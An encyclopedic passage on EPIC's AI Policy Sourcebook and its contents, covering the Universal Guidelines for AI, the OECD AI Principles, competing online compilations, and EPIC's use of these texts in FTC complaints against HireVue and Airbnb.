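# The AI Policy Sourcebook: EPIC's Compilation of AI Governance Documents and Its Successor

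## EPIC and the AI principles that existed by 2019

The AI Policy Sourcebook is a printed collection of documents about how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, published it in September 2019 and again in 2020. Marc Rotenberg, then EPIC's president, edited both editions. He founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in 2020 and, with Eleni Kyriakides, edited the much larger edition that CAIDP published in 2025. EPIC (2019) called the first edition "the first compendium of AI policy" and offered it to policy makers, researchers, journalists and the public.

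A sourcebook reprints primary documents for reference with little commentary, whereas a textbook explains a field and uses extracts to support the explanation. Rotenberg has also co-written several textbooks on privacy law. Most AI policy documents are free online, but institutions revise them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and has revised them twice since. The official version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) now has the wording of 2024, in which the heading of the second principle names the rule of law, human rights and privacy. In 2019 that heading was "Human-centred values and fairness". A lawyer who wants to know what governments agreed to in May 2019 needs the older wording, and can find and cite it in a dated book.

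EPIC is a non-profit founded in 1994 that works through advocacy, research and litigation. EPIC's *About Us* stresses that it has "no clients, no customers, and no shareholders". Rotenberg co-founded it and was its president and executive director until he left in 2020. He had studied computer science and law, and had served as counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee. He came to AI policy from privacy law and from suing and petitioning federal agencies.

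He also already had a format for it. The first edition of Rotenberg's *The privacy law sourcebook* (1998) ran to 439 pages and carried the subtitle "United States law, international law, and recent developments". EPIC advertised the 2000 edition as containing the full texts of most major privacy laws in one volume, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Privacy Act, the European Union's data protection directive and the OECD's privacy guidelines. EPIC kept revising the book. The 2000 edition added Canada's new privacy law, and *The Privacy Law Sourcebook 2018* (Rotenberg, 2018) included the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). EPIC's page for the sourcebook quoted a review from the newsletter Privacy Times, which likened it to the Physicians' Desk Reference, the volume in which American doctors looked up drugs. The comparison is fair, because people consult such a book and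 seldom read it through.

The AI volume has the same editor and plan as the privacy sourcebook, with American and international texts together and a section of further resources. In February 2020, EPIC (2020) listed the new editions of the two books consecutively in its newsletter, in nearly the same words. Rotenberg could fill the privacy book with statutes, but in 2019 there were hardly any AI statutes to reprint. Paul Nemitz, an adviser on justice policy at the European Commission, summed up the AI book's contents as "A lot of interesting prose. No binding law" in a tweet that praised the book and that EPIC reproduced on its sales page.

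### Soft law and the rush of principles

Lawyers call most of that prose soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and declarations that state norms courts cannot enforce. Binding law consists of the statutes, regulations and treaties that create enforceable duties. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University give the usual case for soft law in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Any organisation can write it and amend it quickly, and it can apply across borders, whereas regulation requires long procedures and applies only within a jurisdiction. But no government can levy a fine under soft law, so it works only where the people who sign up have their own reasons to comply. Only about 30% of the texts Gutierrez and Marchant collected publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

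*Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review of ethics guidelines from around the world by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Gutierrez and Marchant counted 634 soft-law programmes published between 2001 and the end of 2019, about 90% of them from the last three of those years. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the larger survey hosted on the OECD's website, reports that 344 of the 634 were recommendations or strategies and only 158 were sets of principles. Others were technical standards or certification schemes. The 158 are the closer comparison with the 84, so the surveys differ less than their totals suggest. In both, most of the documents date from after 2016, so an editor compiling a book like the Sourcebook in 2015 would have had very little to include.

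Jobin and colleagues describe how governments appointed expert committees, often with instructions to draft policy documents, in response to public fears that AI would take jobs, help malicious users and spread bias. The European Commission, Singapore and the British House of Lords all had such committees. Companies published 19 of the 84 texts, the most of any kind of issuer, and government agencies published 18. Google and SAP both released principles in 2018. Twenty-four of the texts addressed only people connected to the issuer, such as its employees or members. Among professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, issued a statement on algorithmic transparency in 2017, and the engineers' association IEEE produced successive versions of a long document on ethical design.

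Jobin and colleagues also note that every issuer had an interest in shaping the ethics of AI to suit its own priorities, and that critics suspected companies of using high-level principles to escape regulation. The Arizona State researchers treat the wish to avoid binding rules as an ordinary incentive. They cite the video game industry as a precedent, where publishers set up their own rating system to keep government out. On that view, a company's principles may be sincere and also help to delay legislation.

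No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, and privacy, EPIC's own subject, in 47. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an African or South American country acting on its own. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers used the same words to mean different things and proposed different measures, which gives readers good reason to want the full texts instead of a summary. EPIC's announcement of the Sourcebook listed the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI first.

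### The Universal Guidelines for AI

The Universal Guidelines came from EPIC's own network. According to The Public Voice's *Mission*, EPIC set up the Public Voice coalition in 1996 to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the internet, largely by bringing civil-society groups together with government officials. Rotenberg helped draft the Guidelines, according to his OECD profile. EPIC circulated a version dated 9 October 2018 for comment, and the coalition released the final text in Brussels on 23 October, at a symposium scheduled before the annual conference of the world's privacy commissioners. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported the release and signed the text.

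The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has a short two-paragraph preamble and twelve provisions. Two are rights of individuals, eight are obligations on institutions and two are prohibitions.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Right to Transparency | Individuals have a right to know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it |
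| Right to Human Determination | Individuals have a right to a final determination by a person |
| Identification Obligation | The public must know which institution is responsible for a system |
| Fairness Obligation | Institutions must keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of their systems |
| Assessment and Accountability Obligation | Institutions should deploy a system only after evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks, and must answer for its decisions |
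| Accuracy, Reliability, and Validity Obligations | Institutions must ensure all three in the decisions |
| Data Quality Obligation | Institutions must establish where their data come from, and assure their quality and relevance |
| Public Safety Obligation | Institutions must assess the risks of systems that control physical devices, and add safety controls |
| Cybersecurity Obligation | Institutions must secure systems against cyber threats |
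| Prohibition on Secret Profiling | No institution may establish or maintain a secret profiling system |
| Prohibition on Unitary Scoring | No national government may keep a general-purpose score on its citizens or residents |
| Termination Obligation | An institution must shut a system down if human control of it is no longer possible |

The coalition also published a commentary, The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018). The twelve provisions are best read with it, because it softens some and strengthens others. The memorandum limits the right to a human determination, which appears absolute in the guidelines. It concedes that nobody can insert a human decision before each action of a self-driving car, and in such cases it reduces the right to a human assessment after the system has failed. It also accepts that an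 individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but insists that an explanation must still be possible. It is stricter than the provision on assessment, because it says that a project should not go ahead if an evaluation reveals substantial risks.

Much of this is data protection law applied to AI. The drafters trace the transparency right to the US Privacy Act, the GDPR and the Council of Europe's privacy convention, and they took the basic arrangement of rights for individuals and duties for institutions from data protection's "fair information practices." They did not try to define AI beyond assuming some degree of automated decision-making, and they limited the scope to systems that affect people's rights.

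The ban on scoring changed most between the October draft and the release. The draft would have barred a national government from keeping "a score" on its citizens or residents, which, read literally, covers any tax agency that ranks returns by fraud risk. The final text bars only a general-purpose score, a single number applied to a person across many areas of life. According to the memorandum, the ban singles out governments because they face nothing comparable to the competition and regulation that might restrain a private company's score.

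EPIC (2018) counted over 200 individuals and 50 organisations supporting the Guidelines on 25 October 2018, two days after the launch. About six months after the release, a notice from the OSA Archivum put the figures at more than 250 experts and 60 organisations from 40 countries. The signatories included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Privacy International, the European consumers' organisation BEUC, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. The totals deserve some caution, because EPIC had opened the list to anyone who agreed, through a form on its website. The 2018 roll reproduced in CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) contains duplicate names, several small software firms and an entry listed as an organisation in Fiji whose name is a random string of characters. The roll shows wide sympathy among privacy scholars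 and consumer groups, but not that any government had accepted the provisions. The coalition asked governments to adopt the Guidelines in national law and international agreements, and until a government does so they remain a non-binding civil-society declaration.

### The OECD AI Principles

Rotenberg took that request to the OECD within weeks. EPIC (2018) reported that he addressed the organisation's Global Strategy Group in Paris in November 2018 and urged member countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines. He had already attended the OECD's AI conference in October 2017 as a steering committee member of CSISAC, the council that represents civil society at the organisation (CSISAC, 2017). When the OECD later formed an expert group to work out its own principles, the membership list included Rotenberg under CSISAC, alongside government officials and employees of IBM and Microsoft who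 represented business.

That group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris and then in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Dubai. An OECD committee turned the group's work into a draft recommendation and approved it in March. On 22 May 2019 the OECD's 36 member countries adopted the recommendation, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD (2019) announced it as the first set of intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI. Rotenberg therefore contributed to both of the texts that his Sourcebook puts first, but much more to the Guidelines than to the OECD recommendation, which dozens of experts and then 42 governments had to accept.

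In its original form, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. Its first part contains five principles, addressed chiefly to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active role in a system's life, including those who deploy or operate it:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Stakeholders should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as lower inequality and protection of the natural environment.
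2. Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as a capacity for human determination.
3. Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should get enough plain information to challenge the outcome.
4. Robustness, security and safety. Systems should function properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep data and decisions traceable and manage risks continuously.
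5. Accountability. AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respect of the other four principles.

The second part contains five recommendations to governments. The first two are to invest in research and development and to foster the shared data and infrastructure that AI depends on. The third is to shape a policy environment that helps trustworthy systems move from research into use, for example by letting developers test them under controlled conditions. The fourth is to prepare workers for changes in the labour market, with training and support for those who lose their jobs. The fifth is to co-operate internationally on technical standards and ways to measure progress. Most of these measures promote the technology, and the Universal Guidelines contain no provisions for doing so.

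An OECD recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD classifies it as a political commitment and expects the governments that adhere to it to do their best to carry it out. The Council asked a committee to monitor implementation and report back within five years, but set no penalty for governments that do nothing. The principles reached beyond the original 42 countries within about a month, when the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, welcomed a set drawn from them at the Osaka summit in June 2019.

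When the OECD announced the AI Principles, it defended this approach by pointing to its 1980 Privacy Guidelines, which also had no legal force but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Rotenberg knew that example well, as EPIC had been reprinting the guidelines alongside statutes in its privacy sourcebook for years.

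## The 2019 and 2020 editions and their contents

EPIC was listing the second edition within three months of the first, and the two paperbacks differ very little. The 2019 edition measures 254 by 178 by 12 millimetres and cost $12.95, according to Next Page Books' listing for *The AI Policy Sourcebook 2019*.

| | 2019 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 216 | 219 |
| ISBN | 978-1-7326139-2-8 | 978-1-7326139-4-2 |
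| Booksellers' date | 7 September 2019 | 1 January 2019 (an error) |
| Earliest known notice from EPIC | 17 September 2019 | 6 December 2019 |

The bookseller's date for the 2020 edition cannot be right. It falls eight months before the first edition, and the book contains principles that a Pentagon advisory board approved in the autumn of 2019. Book databases often show 1 January when only the year is known, so the entry may just mean 2019. That year is plausible, since EPIC listed the book under "Recent EPIC Publications" in its newsletter of 6 December 2019. The companion volume, Rotenberg's *Privacy Law Sourcebook 2020* (2019), has the preceding ISBN and a publication date of 20 November 2019. EPIC dates both books 2020, much as yearbook publishers do, and that is the year to cite.

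Because of its early date, the 2020 edition also almost certainly omits the White House's draft guidance on regulating AI, which gave federal agencies ten principles to consider. The law firm Covington (2020) reported that the White House released the guidance on 7 January 2020. EPIC had already been listing the book for a month by then.

### What the first edition contains

On its sales page for the 2019 edition, EPIC lists a selection of six documents under the heading "Includes". No full table of contents for either edition seems to be available online, so EPIC's general description and early readers' remarks are the only sources on the rest of the book.

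Two of the six, the OECD AI Principles and the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence, are agreements between governments. Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron issued the Canada-France statement in June 2018, endorsing a "human-centric" approach to AI based on human rights and calling for an international study group of experts from government, industry and civil society. That proposal eventually led to the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. The statement is short and contains few commitments, and it is now of interest mostly as the origin of the partnership.

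The European material is more substantial. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts in 2018 and published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The experts defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, left the first of these to existing law, and set out seven requirements for the other two:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
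- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The experts also wrote a long list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the document with the OECD's principles and found no major difference, except that the European text is clearer and more detailed. An engineer could work through the experts' questions one by one, whereas the OECD wrote principles general enough for 42 governments to accept.

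EPIC also advertised material from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but did not name the documents. By September 2019 the Council's bodies had issued an ethical charter on AI in the courts and guidelines on AI and data protection. Given the editor's interests, the most likely candidates are these two documents.

The named U.S. document is Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Trump signed in February 2019. It directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and support worker training. It also required the White House budget office to draft guidance for agencies that regulate uses of AI, which led to the ten draft principles of January 2020. The order mentions civil liberties and privacy, but its main purpose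 is to keep the country ahead of its competitors.

EPIC named two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE, but did not give the titles of their documents. The ACM text is very probably its 2017 statement on algorithmic transparency, which has seven principles. One is that institutions are responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Another is that builders of a system should keep a description of how they collected its training data. The IEEE's main text was *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its March 2019 version runs to 294 pages, according to PT-AI's *Policy Documents & Institutions*, an online list of policy papers. That is 78 pages more than the whole Sourcebook, so Rotenberg can have printed only part of it.

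The same constraint must apply elsewhere in the book. The EU guidelines alone are about 40 pages long in their original layout. The *Privacy Law Sourcebook 2020*, which has nearly the same page size, has 782 pages and weighs more than three times as much as the 2019 AI volume. Rotenberg had room to reprint statutes at length in the privacy book, but in the AI book he had room only for short declarations in full and extracts from anything longer. Readers who want the complete text of a long report will have to get it from the issuer.

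The first edition included corporate texts, since Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, and Frank Pasquale, a law professor, both mentioned them in their endorsements. EPIC does not mention companies in its description of that edition, and added "corporate and civil society AI frameworks" only for the 2020 edition, in the text supplied to booksellers. EPIC has not said which companies the texts came from. The civil-society text it named is the Universal Guidelines for AI, issued by its own coalition.

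The sixth named document, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, comes from his 1942 short story "Runaround". A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov used the laws as a source of plots, many of them about the ways the laws fail, and no legislature has adopted them. They make sense in a reference book because people who write about AI policy often refer to them.

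The book also includes a resources section, which EPIC (2019) described in its newsletter as covering organisations, reports, articles and books from around the world. Such lists go out of date faster than anything else in a sourcebook, but an old one still shows which institutions and books an editor thought important at the time.

### What changed in the 2020 edition

EPIC listed four additions: the Beijing AI Principles, the Defense Innovation Board's AI principles, "policy surveys" and "national AI strategies".

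The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 with Chinese universities and an industry alliance. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. Many resemble those in the OECD's text, such as the ones on controlling risks and respecting privacy. The governance principles also call for "harmony and cooperation" and encourage research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, themes that were less common in Western documents of the time. The first edition of the Sourcebook omitted the principles, although they had come out more than three months earlier, and the second edition added them.

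The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, approved its principles on 31 October 2019. It recommended that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", the most concrete of these terms, means that people must be able to detect when a system is causing unintended harm and to disengage or deactivate it. This is close to the termination obligation in the Universal Guidelines, though the board was writing for an organisation that intended to keep using AI in weapons. The principles were only advice when EPIC began to list the 2020 edition. The Department of Defense adopted a version of them in February 2020.

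EPIC did not say which surveys or strategies it had added, or whether it reprinted them or only listed them. The 2020 edition has only three more pages than its predecessor, and the Beijing principles and the board's five would fill most of those. National strategies tend to be long, and the report that Cédric Villani wrote for the French government in 2018 has 152 pages. Either Rotenberg removed or shortened older material, or the new surveys and strategies consist of brief extracts and references.

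### Whether it was the first compendium

The headline of EPIC's announcement on 17 September 2019 called the book the first reference book on AI policy, and the text called it "the first compendium of AI policy". The second phrase was repeated more widely. CSISAC (2019) used it a day later, booksellers copied it with the rest of EPIC's description, and it appears on CAIDP's *AI Frameworks* page. None of these sources independently supports the claim. Rotenberg sat on CSISAC's steering committee and founded CAIDP.

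The claim is wrong if a compendium is any collection of AI policy texts. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant who has long written about privacy and technology, had put one on his website by 10 February 2019 and expanded it on 15 April, five months before EPIC's book. He called it a sourcebook. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) gives citations and excerpts for 22 documents, from Asimov's laws to the European Commission's final guidelines. It includes three of the six documents on EPIC's list for the 2019 edition, as well as texts from the ACM and the IEEE. The OECD principles are missing because the OECD had not yet adopted them. Clarke also included texts from Google, IBM, Sony and Microsoft, whereas EPIC named no companies.

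Clarke combined the 22 documents with eight sets of principles from more general work on the ethics of information technology, and distilled all 30 into 50 principles for responsible AI. He then scored each of the 22 by how many of the 50 it reflected "at least modestly". The ACM's statement scored 5, as did an extended version of Asimov's laws that Clarke had drawn from the later stories. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 and which deal partly with superintelligence, scored 11, and a European Parliament text on robotics scored 16. The scores measure breadth, so a document can score well by mentioning many subjects in vague terms. The ACM's statement was bound to score low because it covers little besides algorithmic decisions, while the list also includes physical safety and the environment. Still, the scores let readers compare the documents,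 and EPIC did not advertise anything similar in its book.

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who works on the theory and ethics of AI, kept the online list that gives the length of the IEEE document. It has more than 40 entries, from a European "roboethics roadmap" of 2006 to the American defence principles of 2019. It gives titles and links but does not reprint the documents. The list has no starting date, so it is hard to say how much of it existed before September 2019. Müller stopped adding documents at the end of 2019, "when every government, association and society started producing such work", according to PT-AI. Apart from Asimov's laws, the documents that EPIC named all date from 2018 or 2019. Müller's list covers the preceding decade much better and includes safety standards for industrial robots, which suggests how much the subject had concerned roboticists before privacy lawyers took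 an interest in it.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, built the largest of the three. It opened an online inventory of ethics guidelines in 2019, after the EU experts had finished their work in April. In the launch notice, *Launch of our ‘AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory’*, the group called its overview "certainly not complete" and asked readers to send in what it had missed. A year later, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) counted more than 160 documents, only ten of which had practical means of enforcement. Readers could search and filter the documents, which they cannot do in a printed book, but the inventory links to the guidelines rather than reproducing their text.

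Keeping such a directory up to date proved difficult. According to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, the group last updated the list in April 2020 and stopped accepting submissions in April 2024. It had no dedicated funding for the work, and it tried but failed to get volunteers to maintain the list. The 167 entries remain online as an archive. Two of the three free collections therefore stopped growing within months of EPIC's second edition, and Clarke has made only editorial corrections to his since April 2019.

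EPIC's narrower claim, to have published the first reference book, is better supported. Clarke, Müller and AlgorithmWatch all published on the web. The review of 84 guidelines by Jobin and colleagues, published on 2 September 2019, was a journal article that analysed the documents without reprinting them. No earlier printed volume of AI policy documents is known. Rotenberg has since used the more defensible wording in *AI Policies Redux*, a post for Communications of the ACM. He wrote that he had compiled "the first reference book on AI policies" and had meant it as a ready reference like his books on privacy law.

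### Reception

Nearly all the published comments on the book come from EPIC's own sales pages. Lewis called it "an invaluable assembly". Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, called it "required reading for a necessary conversation" and warned that transparency and fairness would not come without vigilance. Pasquale, the author of *The Black Box Society*, recommended it to both newcomers and people with long experience in the field. Steve Lohr, a technology journalist, praised the opening overview as a succinct summary of the issues.

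EPIC chose these endorsements to sell the book, and three of the four endorsers had ties to EPIC. Its newsletter identified Lewis and Turkle as members of its Advisory Board when it quoted them. EPIC (2017) had also announced that Turkle was joining its Board of Directors, and Pasquale is listed on EPIC's *Advisory Board* page. Lewis and Pasquale had both written for an anthology on privacy that Rotenberg co-edited in 2015. The sales page lists the endorsers' academic posts or books but not their ties to EPIC. It also carries the same endorsements for both editions, so a buyer can't learn from them about the material added in 2020.

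In endorsing the book, Pasquale described it as a "focused, thoughtfully curated collection", which is more accurate than Lohr's description of the collection of principles and declarations as "comprehensive". Researchers had already found 84 sets of ethics guidelines by the time the book came out, and these could not all fit in 216 pages with an introduction and a bibliography.

Paul Nemitz, the European Commission adviser, was the most critical of the people EPIC quoted, although he too recommended the book. He had argued in 2018 that codes of ethics could not replace legislation on AI, and he read the Sourcebook as evidence for that view. He said it contained "No binding law", which is true of almost everything in it. The one partial exception among the named documents is the executive order, which bound federal agencies but gave citizens no rights they could enforce in court and placed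 no duties on companies. Rotenberg had little binding law to choose from, since work on the EU's AI Act had not yet begun.

Nemitz added that the more valuable a corporation was, the less its ethics text meant. Haas and Gießler's findings only partly support this. They found that companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, but governments did little better, mostly issuing recommendations to their own administrations. Neither they nor Nemitz compared the texts of larger and smaller firms.

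No one seems to have published an independent review of either edition. That is common for reference books from small publishers, but it means no outside reader has publicly checked how Rotenberg abridged the longer documents or how accurately he reproduced the rest.

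## The civil-liberties view and the use of the texts in EPIC's complaints

In his introduction to the Sourcebook, Rotenberg describes two possible futures. In the first, people use AI as one tool among many, and fundamental rights, the rule of law and democratic institutions are secure. In the second, AI displaces workers, reproduces existing social problems and hides its results in "layers of complexity and opacity that humans simply come to accept". He ends the passage, which EPIC quotes on its sales page, by remarking that important policy choices lie ahead.

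Few readers would prefer the second future, but it reflects a privacy lawyer's fears. Rotenberg fears most that people will stop asking why a system reached its decision. An official worried about American competitiveness, the main concern of the executive order that the book reprints, might have described a country that loses its lead or regulates useful products out of existence. Someone worried about superintelligence might have described machines that nobody can stop.

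EPIC's advertising shows the same preference. It presents the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI together as "global AI frameworks", although 42 governments adopted the Principles and EPIC's own coalition issued the Guidelines. EPIC openly preferred the Guidelines. In its February 2020 newsletter, it recommended them as "the baseline for AI Policy", and EPIC's *AI and Human Rights* reports that it proposed them as the basis for federal legislation.

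EPIC took a side in the introduction and the advertising, but much less in the choice and order of the documents. Rotenberg reprinted a Trump executive order and corporate texts, and in 2020 he added principles from a Pentagon advisory board and a Beijing research institute. A reader who distrusts EPIC can compare its coalition's Guidelines with these. The order does not favour the Guidelines either, judging by EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce*, which cites four documents by their page numbers in the 2020 edition. The OECD text is on pages 111 to 121, while the Guidelines are on pages 170 to 175, after the documents from the ACM and the IEEE. The Guidelines' twelve short provisions would not fill six pages, so Rotenberg probably printed the explanatory memorandum with them.

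### How the two texts treat transparency

Presenting the two texts together matters because they differ in strength even where they cover the same subject. On transparency, the OECD in 2019 asked AI actors for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art" to help people understand AI in general, know when they are dealing with a system, and understand outcomes that affect them. People harmed by an outcome should also be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The Public Voice gives every individual "the right to know the basis of an AI decision" about them, including the factors, logic and techniques used.

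Suppose a company rejects a job applicant after software has scored a video interview. Under the OECD's wording, the company should tell the applicant something about how the software reached its score, but it has considerable discretion over what is meaningful and what suits the context. It might argue that full disclosure would let later applicants game the test. The Guidelines don't give the company that discretion, so the applicant could demand the factors, logic and techniques behind the result. An applicant who got the job could do the same, because the right does not depend on harm.

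The OECD's version has some advantages over the Guidelines. It applies even when people interact with a system that makes no decision about them, and it expressly mentions challenging an outcome. The Guidelines provide for a final determination by a person but no explicit right to contest it. The words "state of art" also allow for cases where developers cannot explain what a complex model has done. Governments could agree to this wording more easily, though a rejected applicant would find it harder to rely on.

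The difference has since grown. In its 2024 revision, the OECD asks for easy-to-understand information about data, factors, processes or logic only "where feasible and useful", a condition absent from the 2019 text. But it also extends this information to everyone a system affects, including those it has not harmed.

The 2019 OECD text has no counterpart to the Guidelines' termination obligation or to their two prohibitions, on secret profiling and on general-purpose government scores. The OECD came closest to banning secret profiling when it asked that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A company could meet that request with a notice on its website and still build profiles that its customers never see. The 42 governments probably had reasons to avoid a flat ban, since police and intelligence agencies routinely keep secret profiles.

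The 2019 text mentions termination only in a definition, which states that operators may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running. In 2024 the OECD added a clause calling for mechanisms, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The clause is broader than the Guidelines in that it covers dangers that arise well before anyone loses control. But it calls only for the ability to shut a system down, while the Guidelines oblige the institution to do so.

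### The HireVue complaint

EPIC used both texts against a company within two months of announcing the book. On 6 November 2019 it asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, to investigate HireVue. This Utah company sold software that assessed job applicants through recorded video interviews and games. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, more than 700 employers used the assessments, and facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of an applicant's score. Applicants could not see their scores or find out how the algorithms had produced them.

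The first of EPIC's two charges was deception. HireVue told applicants that it did not use facial recognition, but the FTC had defined the term broadly enough to include technology that reads expressions or emotions from a face. This charge required only a false or unsupported statement by the company, so it did not depend on AI principles.

The second charge was unfairness, and here EPIC brought in the OECD Principles and the Guidelines. Congress limited the FTC's power over unfair practices in 1994 by adding a test to the FTC Act. The U.S. Code (2018) prints it as 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), and it has three conditions, all of which the FTC must establish:

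1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

EPIC argued that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, and that they could not avoid this harm because hundreds of large employers used the assessments and did not let applicants opt out. As for benefits, EPIC said that HireVue had shown no legitimate purpose for its secret algorithms and that employers had long had other ways to judge candidates.

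The AI Incident Database, an online collection of reports about AI failures, reproduces EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), which has a separate part on the AI texts. EPIC alleged that HireVue had violated the OECD Principles because applicants could not understand, evaluate or challenge its assessments, and because nobody could hold the company accountable for them. It also alleged, under the Guidelines, that HireVue gave applicants no access to its training data, factors, logic or techniques, and that the company had not adequately weighed the risks, ensured accurate, reliable and valid results, or established that the assessments were free of unfair bias.

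In its summary of the case, EPIC lists the provisions that it said HireVue had breached:

| OECD AI Principles | Universal Guidelines for AI |
|---|---|
| Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Robustness, security and safety | Accuracy, reliability and validity |
| Accountability | Assessment and accountability |

The list covers every OECD principle except the one on inclusive growth, but only four of the twelve Guidelines. EPIC left out the ban on secret profiling and the right to a human determination, and chose provisions close to the OECD principles. That was sensible in a complaint to an American agency, because the United States had endorsed the OECD text.

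The Guidelines helped EPIC's case by making the institution responsible for accuracy and fairness. Outsiders can hardly prove that a secret algorithm is biased or inaccurate, but under the Guidelines EPIC could count the lack of evidence that HireVue's algorithm was accurate and fair against the company. Under Section 45(n), however, the FTC needs grounds to find that injury has happened or is likely, and a company's failure to prove its product sound does not establish either.

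### Whether AI principles are "established public policies"

EPIC linked the principles to the statute through the phrase "established public policies" in § 45(n). It claimed that the OECD Principles were such policies but described the Guidelines only as "recommended standards". In its summary of the HireVue case, EPIC wrote that the FTC "is expected to consider" established public policies when it decides whether a practice is unfair.

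The statute, however, provides only that the FTC "may consider established public policies as evidence to be considered with all other evidence", and its next sentence bars the FTC from using them as "a primary basis" for its decision. EPIC repeated the phrase "expected to consider" in its summary of the Airbnb case and in its 2020 petition, and none of the three documents mentions this restriction. Even if the OECD Principles qualified as established public policies, the FTC could not have condemned HireVue mainly for violating them. It would still have had to show injury, using the Principles only as supporting evidence.

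It is doubtful that they qualified. In its policy statement on unfairness, the FTC (1980) said that any public policy it relied on heavily should appear in formal sources such as statutes, court decisions or the Constitution, and should be widely shared rather than the decision of a single state or court. The OECD Principles easily meet the second requirement but fit the first badly, because they are a non-binding recommendation. No government backs the Guidelines, so they fail the first requirement outright.

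EPIC could have found some support in the same statement. The FTC described public policy as established "by statute, common law, industry practice, or otherwise", which leaves the category somewhat open. It also said that public policies matter more when objective evidence of injury is hard to obtain, as it is when a company keeps its algorithm secret. The Principles might have helped to persuade the FTC that hidden scoring harms people, although they could not replace evidence about HireVue's applicants.

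Over time EPIC dropped the distinction between the two texts. In its public announcement of the HireVue complaint, EPIC (2019) had already called both "baseline standards". When it announced the Airbnb complaint, EPIC (2020) called both "established public policies". Its summary of that case repeats this in the first paragraph, although the later passage that ties the phrase to the FTC Act names only the OECD text. In its *Supplemental Letter* (2022) on Airbnb, EPIC told the FTC directly that both were established policies within the meaning of the Act. No change in the Guidelines' legal status explains this. They were not law in the United States in 2020, when the National Law Review's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI-Based Facial Scanning Software* (2020) called them non-binding, and EPIC's letter did not cite any later adoption.

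### The Airbnb complaint and the petition for a rule

EPIC announced the Airbnb complaint on 27 February 2020. Airbnb had bought Trooly, a company that held a patent on software for judging whether a person is trustworthy. The patent describes a system that searches social media posts, blogs and databases, looks for signs of traits such as narcissism or psychopathy, and adjusts a person's score according to the scores of their associates. Airbnb disclosed that it scored every reservation for risk, but not how. EPIC inferred much of its case from the patent, though it had conceded in its petition earlier that month that nobody outside Airbnb knew which of the software's capabilities the company used.

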